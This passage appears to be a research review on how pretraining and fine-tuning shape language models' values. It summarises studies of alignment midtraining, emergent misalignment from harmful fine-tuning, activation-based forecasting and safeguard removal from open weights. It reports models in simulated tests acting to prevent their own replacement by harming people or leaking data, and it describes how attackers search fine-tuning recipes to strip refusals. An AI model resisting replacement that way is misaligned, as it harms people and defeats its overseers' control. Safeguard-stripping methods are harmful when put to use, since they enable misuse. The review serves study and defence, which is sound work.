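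Assistant data does not explain every refusal. LLaMA 1 was pretrained on text from before ChatGPT but refused about half of the requests, and removing the refusal direction found in the base model did not stop these refusals. They were short and blunt, and the model often claimed not to understand or know how to help, as people also do online. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13%. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so their figures include these confused answers.

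### When Olmo 3's values changed

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the model from every stage of training. Researchers used them to track the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the base model through SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning.

They used 43,960 requests, each of which brings two of 265 values into conflict. A judge model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the value with the higher score won. A Bradley-Terry model then turned these contests into a ranking. It gives each value i a strength s(i) and assumes that

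probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. It changed less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Instruction SFT raised cautious values, such as sensitivity to trauma, in the ranking. DPO lowered them again, and safety ranked low in the finished model. Preference training therefore had a larger effect here than in most of Bhatia and colleagues' runs on standard preference datasets.

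The 265 values are not independent measurements. For some of them, refusing is the answer that most favours the value, so a model that refuses more often scores higher on all of them. When the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, the cautious values still tended to move together, though less closely.

They also trained the instruction-SFT version on a subset of the DPO pairs, once as published and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The swapped pairs, which favoured caution, changed its values more. SFT had already made the model more cautious, so it was easier to push it further that way than to reverse the change. At least some of Olmo's resistance may therefore come from SFT rather than pretraining.

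### Pretraining on documents about AI

Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining itself to test whether a model that reads about misaligned AI learns to behave that way. They compared four models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines. This cut 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. The last two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of the data (5.5 billion tokens). The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned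 action in the other's.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which closely followed Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages. SFT alone used about 4 billion tokens.

Each test question describes a scenario and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 were also the starting point for the synthetic documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on those questions. It also includes models that received only 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, either during midtraining or in a final billion tokens of training after it. The last column shows results with a system prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

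| Pretraining text about AI | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
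| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that outlasted post-training. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time with the prompt, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The gap was 36 points before post-training and 24 points after it, so about two thirds remained. On the 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the final rates were 7% and 31%.

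Some of this gap may reflect weak post-training. OLMo-2 7B, a released model that never saw these documents, scored 7.7% with the same prompt. Tice and colleagues note that their safety data mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. They say this mismatch is why the models pretrained on aligned documents became slightly worse without the prompt. Olmo 3's DPO recipe, which made Olmo itself less cautious, may have contributed.

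### Why text about misaligned AI helped

The model with misaligned documents throughout also finished better than the unfiltered model, at 21% against 34%. This fits poorly with both the idea that models become what they read about and the idea that a strong prior makes a model resistant. With the prompt, post-training lowered this model's rate by 30 points and the unfiltered model's by 11, although they started only six points apart.

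Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target later. They draw on *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum with many abusive posts. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But linear probes also identified toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan data than from those of a model trained with none. When the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on none, though the benefit held only up to a point.

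In their explanation, a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. In a toy transformer, patterns that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, and adding more examples of them reduced the overlap. Suppressing a concept that has its own distinct direction does less damage to the others.

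This explanation goes further than its evidence, because steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and post-training changes them. The models that received misaligned documents late offer a partial check. With the prompt, post-training lowered their misalignment rates by 25 and 31 points, about as much as it lowered the rate of the model exposed throughout. This suggests that seeing these documents made misalignment easier to reduce even when the exposure came late, and that the late models ended worse than the unfiltered model because they started much higher.

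Tice and colleagues also report that, in the model exposed throughout, misalignment fell sharply within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. They cannot explain the drop. Midtraining introduced multiple-choice questions, so the earlier scores may partly reflect the model's inexperience with that format. Each condition had only one training run, and the error bars cover differences between prompts but not between runs.

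### Further training, harmless and harmful

Tice and colleagues trained their models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions to see whether the models would return to their earlier behaviour. All of them stayed near the level they had reached after post-training, rather than drifting back towards the base model's level as elasticity predicts. The test was mild, however, since the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training.

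By contrast, harmful data made all four main models broadly misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned them with rank-32 LoRA adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every dataset had this effect, and no pretraining condition did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when a user asked what to do as ruler of the world.

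The aligned documents therefore gave the model a better starting point but did not make it resistant to this kind of fine-tuning. The documents' effect may have been too narrow. They barely changed the base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism.

### Early or late

The same experiment shows how much starting early helped. Without the system prompt, post-training raised the misalignment rate by 4 points in the model trained on aligned documents throughout, by 18 points in the midtraining-only model and by 14 points in the model that saw them last. The documents' effect eroded least in the first model, but that model had ten times as many of them. The late documents had a stronger effect before post-training, so the final rates were close, at 13% for documents throughout and 15% for documents at the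 very end. The midtraining-only model finished worse, at 24%. A simple effect of timing would not produce this order, so some of these differences may be chance.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they added refusals and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger. They trained a fourth model only on safe text. They then gave all the models the same instruction training, followed by one pass through a set of mathematics problems.

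With ordinary sampling, the model that started at 20% was the safest after the mathematics training. Starting at 0% was best only with a decoding method that discards continuations the model is likely to tag as harmful. Among the base models, those trained only on safe text were the least safe, which fits the 4chan result. An earlier start also meant more safety text in total, so the comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But if quantity were all that mattered, starting at 0% should have been best with ordinary sampling too.

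### Compassion for animals

Much smaller amounts of text can also change a model's values, but the change may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,500 to 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents present concern for animals as something that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop, and as good practice in many fields. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions with answers that show compassion for animals.

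They tested both with 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and other subjects. A judge model marked each answer as a pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it suggested less harmful alternatives. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and repeated the test:

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
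| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The first row is not a fair comparison of formats because the document model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. It learned from every token in its documents, 5.12 million in total, while the question-and-answer model learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens and totaled 0.19 million. The question-and-answer model may hardly have changed, since its score of 40.4% was slightly below the 44.8% scored by a control model trained on documents about urban density in a separate experiment. Matching the token counts would require either cutting the document set to fewer than 100 documents or using about 27 times as many questions.

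The model trained on documents lost its advantage after 5,000 unrelated examples, even though its training included 27 times as many relevant tokens.

But the model may have kept its compassion. The gap closed partly because the other model improved by 10 points during the second half of the unrelated training. Ordinary instruction training alone raises scores on this test (from 10% to between 17% and 20% in base Llama), presumably because the model gets better at answering questions. Both models in the last row also had pro-animal training, so the row doesn't show how either would compare with a model that had none. In another experiment, the animal documents made a model more compassionate towards people than the urban density documents did, and that difference remained after further instruction training.

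Another possible problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had other models write the documents, scores fell from 46.7% to 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 37.3% with Grok 4 Fast. They attribute the drop to the quality of the documents, but the judge may also give higher scores to answers in its own style.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained base Llama on about 5,400 documents, and SFT greatly reduced its compassion scores too, though reinforcement learning did not. Quantity may matter more than order, since even the smallest dose in *Alignment Pretraining*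 was about 100 times larger. That training also updated all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

### Documents that change what a fine-tune teaches

Midtraining can also affect how a model generalizes from later training. In their work on model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues trained two copies of base Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same taste in cheese. The first copy's documents tied it to affordability, and the second's tied it to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics. A researcher who tested only political opinions could have called the second copy malleable and the first resistant, although both had the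 same architecture, original pretraining and fine-tuning data.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, placing models in a simulated company where they could prevent their own replacement by harming people or leaking data. Midtraining on 41 million tokens about the intended values, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without midtraining, cut them only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough of this reasoning data, however, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero without midtraining.

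### Conflicting examples and reinforcement learning

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter for sharing out the work fairly, and another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then gave it instruction training, followed by 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter is also the cheapest.

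When the two motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive, and the rates fell to 13% and 46%.

The conflict was larger than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted either motive. All the evidence that could distinguish the two therefore counted against the midtrained one. It is still remarkable that 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens. In another version, 10% of the examples favoured each motive, and both midtrained motives still weakened.

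The charter-trained model discussed and endorsed the charter about as much after the conflicting examples as it did without them, but its choices had mostly reversed. Its values would therefore have seemed to persist if measured only by a questionnaire.

Midtraining also generalized poorly to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not illustrate. The charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described these rules without showing an AI applying them. Gemma 3 4B did not respond to midtraining at any dose up to 50 million tokens.

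Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In Gemma 4 26B, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests whether midtraining documents can limit how far the effects of a harmful fine-tune spread. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super base model first learns from these documents that AIs behave unsafely only when a special marker is present, and is then fine-tuned on risky advice paired with that marker. According to Baines and colleagues, this work found that midtraining can shape which traits spread from later training, but that the result is sensitive to the training settings.

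### Persistence in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated the experiment with aligned and misaligned documents, using a model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. The model trained on 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

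On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents still did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In realistic chat tests, including one for deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT, these two models usually did about equally well, and at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of document. In tasks where the models acted on their own, the three did not differ significantly on average.

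OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, which helps it learn good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This would also fit the awkward result for misaligned documents in the smaller models. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now says the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that large developers use.

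The best evidence that early values persist comes from models with 6.9 billion parameters, which kept most of their advantage through about 4 billion tokens of SFT, a round of DPO and some harmless further training. The values eroded less when the documents were spread across pretraining than when they were added at the end, but the final misalignment rate was only about two points lower without the system prompt and almost the same with it. The larger experiments all added their documents after pretraining, so they don't test whether an earlier start would have helped the values survive reinforcement learning or conflicting examples. Testing that would require training one model with the documents at the start of pretraining and another with the same number at the end, then counting how many opposing examples it takes to reverse each.

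## What activations reveal about the shifts a model will take

If pretraining leaves a model prone to particular shifts, there may be signs of this inside the model before fine-tuning. Researchers have looked for such signs in activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Reading activations takes much less computing power than fine-tuning, so a reliable sign would be useful to developers. It could also show how much of a model's resistance comes from the model itself rather than the fine-tuning recipe.

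### Traits as directions

Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in a model's activations, as refusal does in some base models. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and others, 2025) found directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy, and used them to monitor, predict and limit the effects of fine-tuning.

To extract a direction for malice, researchers prompt a model to answer questions as an evil character and then as a harmless one. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or out of character. The researchers average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers and subtract:

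v = (mean activation over evil answers) − (mean activation over harmless answers)

They then add a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the model answers new questions. If the answers become more malicious, v affects behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

These directions form early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still steered the finished assistant. Pretraining kept refining them, since the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Results were similar in Apertus 8B. Post-training therefore seems to adjust traits that a model already represents, which fits the idea of a pretraining prior. But if every model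 has a direction for malice, the presence of that direction does not explain why some models shift further than others.

Models differ in how they respond to steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Qwen already expressed three of them strongly, and steering amplified the other 16. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were already strong, seven could be amplified and four hardly responded. The researchers could not extract a direction for malice because the model refused to write evil answers. However, a direction taken from a fine-tuned copy worked on the original, so the refusals had hidden the trait without removing it.

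The two models' results may not be directly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues added the same multiples of the raw vector in both, and this may have pushed one model harder than the other. A model that resists steering may also change easily when fine-tuning alters its weights.

### Projecting training data onto a direction

The same direction can be used to estimate how a dataset will change a model. For each prompt x in the dataset, take the dataset's answer y and the answer y' that the model would have written itself. If h is the average activation over an answer, the projection difference is

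ΔP = (1/N) Σ [ h(x, y) − h(x, y') ] · v / ‖v‖

where N is the number of prompts and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A positive value means that the dataset's answers lie further along the trait direction than the model's own, so training on them should strengthen the trait.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and v were (3, 4), which has length 5. If the activations for the dataset's answers average (4, 7), their projection onto v is (3×4 + 4×7)/5 = 8.0. If those for the model's own answers average (3, 5), their projection is 5.8, so ΔP is 2.2. If a second model had the same v but its own answers averaged (4, 6.5), ΔP would be 0.4. The second model's answers are already much like the dataset's, so it has less to learn.

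The measure could in principle predict differences between models, but raw projections are not comparable because typical activations can be far larger in one model than in another. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* found that activation size differed by a factor of about 80 among four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it divided each model's projections by that model's average activation size.

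### Why a broad change might be easier than a narrow one

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice often makes it worse in general, not just wrong about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li and colleagues, cites a 2026 paper by Soligo and others as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

"Easier" can mean more efficient or more stable. The broad solution is more efficient if it achieves the same training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if adding noise to the weights raises its loss less. Pretraining could produce both advantages. People who give reckless advice on one subject often do so on others, so a model may learn a single feature for recklessness. Fine-tuning then only has to strengthen that feature, whereas for a narrow solution the model also has to learn to limit the recklessness to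 one subject. If models differ in how well they learned such features, the same data could make one model broadly misaligned and leave another's behaviour on other subjects unchanged.

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning suggests that the easiest solution depends on the recipe as well as on pretraining.

However, Li and colleagues found that general misalignment probably has no single direction. They fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3.1-32B on different harmful datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with an average of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. A model may therefore have several easy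 routes to bad behaviour, and a dataset's format may affect which one it takes.

A projection could also mislead by picking up surface features such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few aligned examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length.

### Forecasting changes in values

Activations can help predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far the activations for each of 822 user prompts were from the average for the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In Qwen 2.5 models, Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded beforehand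 to explain 22% to 52% of the variation in how aligned the answers were from prompt to prompt. Both results concern differences between prompts within one model.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted how preference training would change the values of Olmo 3 7B. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one and projected the difference onto a direction for each value. The projections predicted how the values would change relative to one another, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

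But most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often after DPO. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this simpler shift, so a forecast of 265 values may largely be a forecast of how often the model refuses. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also found that training on Olmo's preference data made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after SFT.

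Activations seem to provide information that the text alone does not. On a dataset of buggy code, activations predicted the loss of cautious values moderately well, while a comparison based on text embeddings could not predict it. But the activation method only ranks the changes within a model and does not predict their size, so it cannot identify which of two models will change more.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, did try to predict the size of a shift. They used datasets that look harmless but give a model a hidden preference, such as a fondness for pandas. They averaged the activations over a dataset and added a multiple of that average to the untrained model's activations while it named its favourite animal, place or leader. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the target:

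| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were close, the third was far too low, and the fourth was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result from a range of multiples, which makes the method look more accurate than it would have if they had fixed the multiple in advance.

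The method predicted 23.2% panda answers from Qwen2.5-32B, slightly fewer than from Qwen3-14B. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B actually gave 63.4%, more than twice as many as Qwen3-14B.

### Predicting from the text of a dataset

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test that does not use activations. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Each forecast estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure mode. The increase counts only if it is statistically significant and exceeds the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

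In their method, one language model inspects the dataset and writes a report, and another scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: how often the failure mode emerged in earlier runs, the dataset's score for it, the dataset's highest score for any failure mode, and how often the target model showed the behaviour before fine-tuning.

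Chen and colleagues tested the regression on datasets it had not seen and on five models more capable than those it had learned from. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it did not, the regression assigned the higher probability to the first about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801). On a test set with equal numbers of both, it was right 69.7% of the time. Among language models that forecast directly from a prompt, the best had an AUROC of 0.653.

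### Differences between datasets and differences between models

A forecast can look accurate overall but fail to predict which model will change more. In this invented example, two models train on a mild dataset and a strong one:

| Dataset | Model | Forecast score | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 1.2 | 2 |
| Mild | B | 1.0 | 6 |
| Strong | A | 5.2 | 30 |
| Strong | B | 5.0 | 45 |

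The correlation between forecast and shift is 0.94 only because the forecast separates the mild dataset from the strong one. Within each dataset, the forecast ranks the models wrongly.

Three of the four inputs to the regression in *Alignment Forecasting* are the same for every model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling the system "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". Only the fourth input, the rate before fine-tuning, differs between models, and removing it lowered the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.782 in a version fitted without the validation data.

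In the *Alignment Forecasting* training runs, the model still accounted for 19% of the variation in whether a failure emerged, compared with 33% for the dataset and 8% for the failure mode. The remaining 40% combines noise with cases where a model reacted unusually to a particular dataset. These figures appear to conflict with EMERGE, where models ranked similarly on most datasets. But *Alignment Forecasting* reduces each result to yes or no, which adds noise, and adjusts for each model's usual drift, which removes some of any general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

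Fine-tunes of a single model also shift by very different amounts depending on their data. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma-3-12B. In many categories of misalignment, the standard deviation of the shifts exceeded their average.

When training changes one trait, the other traits that change with it are partly the same across models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other traits. Training for cooperation, for example, made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. After SFT, the best predictor of these side effects in one model was the effect of the same training on the other two, with a correlation of 0.71. Forecasts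 by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35.

The training method affected the pattern more than the model did, since the side effects of SFT and GRPO had a correlation of only 0.42. But two of the three models were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so models may look more alike here than they are. The correlations also don't measure how large the side effects are overall. If every side effect were twice as large in one model as in another, the correlation would still be 1.

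Hunter and colleagues also found changes that did not depend on the trait they were training. In Qwen3.5-9B, these changes moved the model towards its base version, as elasticity predicts. They could equally reflect damage to what the model learned in post-training, and drift in one model does not explain why models differ.

Even after fine-tuning has begun, the same activation reading can mean different things in different models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracked seven trait directions during training. Most of the movement in four models followed a shared direction, and monitors fitted to each model missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints on new datasets. But one version of a monitor fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B. Refitting it on that model's data reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor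 transferred well to Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not explain the failure.

### A test across models

A proper test would hold the dataset fixed and rank the models. EMERGE already provides shifts for eight models on thirteen datasets. Researchers could extract each model's trait directions the same way, compute the projection difference for every dataset, and divide it by how much the model's answers vary along that direction. They could then check whether the models with the largest scaled differences on each dataset also shifted most.

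Eight models are too few for a firm answer. On any one dataset, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.45 for 20 models. The models rank similarly on most of the thirteen datasets, so these would not count as thirteen independent tests, and the forecast should have to beat a simple guess that each model will shift as much as it did on the other datasets.

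The test would also need new training runs, because activations recorded before fine-tuning contain no information about the learning rate or the adapter. If the adapter missed the relevant weights, a projection might correctly indicate that harmful data conflicts with Qwen3.8-27B's usual answers and still fail to predict the model's near-zero shift. For a fair comparison, each model should therefore be trained at several learning rates.

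Researchers could also estimate each model's sharpness and use it as a rival predictor. If projections ranked the models correctly and sharpness did not, that would favour a prior about content. If sharpness did better, even on harmless data, the loss landscape would be the more likely explanation.

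## Deliberate removal of safeguards from open weights

If every model is fine-tuned with the same recipe, a small shift in one of them is weak evidence that it is safe to release, because someone who wants to remove its safeguards can try many recipes and needs only one to work. Suppose a safeguard has a 90% chance of surviving each recipe, and an attacker tries 40 recipes with independent results. The chance that the safeguard survives all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Real recipes resemble one another, so the true chance would be higher.

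Developers also can't undo a release. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose copies nobody can recall. Users can also switch off any filter that a developer ships alongside the weights, which leaves only the safeguards in the weights themselves. Yet gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which Casper and colleagues knew of published tests of harmful fine-tuning from before the release.

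### Searching for the worst case

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging attack configuration for each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models include base models, assistants, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The researchers used nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data that a well-meaning user might choose, and one alters its internal representations while it runs. An automated search tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model.

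A judge model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on compliance and on how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers kept the highest-scoring configuration that preserved at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could choose a model that complied with every request but could answer few questions correctly. In one unrestricted search, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

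The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning were similarly effective, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. Larger models were no safer in a smaller test with a single kind of attack. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

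Post-training seemed to help Qwen3 models resist, but not Llama 3 models. This table gives the average score across malicious attacks from a second judge, which Hossain and colleagues used to check the first:

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
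| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

At 8 billion parameters, the gap is only 0.03 in each family, which is too small to conclude much from. The larger gaps are also hard to interpret, because the score combines willingness with skill. After tampering, the Llama assistants refused about as often as the base models but gave better answers to harmful requests, so post-training may have made them more capable without changing their resistance. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base versions and also gave worse answers to harmful requests.

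### A narrow spread and a wide one

The worst-case scores of the undefended 7-to-8-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.04. In EMERGE, which used the same recipe for every model, average shifts ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Searching for a suitable recipe for each model could close much of such a gap, for example by finding a lower learning rate for a model that needs one because its loss landscape is sharper.

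But the two studies also measure different things. EMERGE tests whether bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data. The malicious attacks in TamperBench aim to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the test measures that compliance. A model could lose its refusals easily and still not become deceptive or power-hungry. Responses to requests for help with weapons shifted least in EMERGE. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that all eight models had durable refusals, although the training data hardly tested those refusals.

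The scales also differ, because Hossain and colleagues report the final score, whereas EMERGE reports the rise as a share of the available room. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering and 0.90 after the worst attack, a rise of 0.26, or 0.72 of the available room. Final scores near the top of the scale can make models look alike even if they started far apart. To find out how much of EMERGE's spread comes from its fixed recipe, researchers would have to repeat it with a separate search for each model while keeping its tests on unrelated subjects.

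A worst-case score also does not show how much training an attack took. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore tested eleven models every 100 steps during fine-tuning. Each test multiplied safety (the share of hazardous-biology questions the model got wrong) by capability (its average accuracy on general tests), and each model's score was the area under the resulting curve. Size did not predict the ranking. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.334, higher than both Qwen3 4B (0.284) and Qwen3 0.6B (0.277).

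However, this measure also depends on what a model knew before fine-tuning. The more knowledgeable of two models can rank lower even if both resist fine-tuning completely. If one answers 40% of the hazardous questions correctly and has a capability of 0.60, it scores (1 − 0.40) × 0.60 = 0.36. If the other answers 70% correctly and has a capability of 0.75, it scores (1 − 0.70) × 0.75 = 0.225.

### Defences added after training

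Most defences train a finished model to withstand tampering. In TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the developer simulates attacks during training. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. In each round, TAR then fine-tunes a copy of the model to break the safeguard, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well. If w stands for the weights, training minimises

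a · T(attack(w)) + b · R(w)

where attack(w) is the set of weights after the simulated attack. T is low if the safeguard survived, R is low if the model kept its ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between them.

When T rewarded only a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertain predictions, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

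They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on knowledge and five on refusals:

| Measure | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly after attack | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical-security questions answered correctly after attack | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity questions answered correctly after attack | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge before attack (biosecurity version) | 67.3% | 54.7% |
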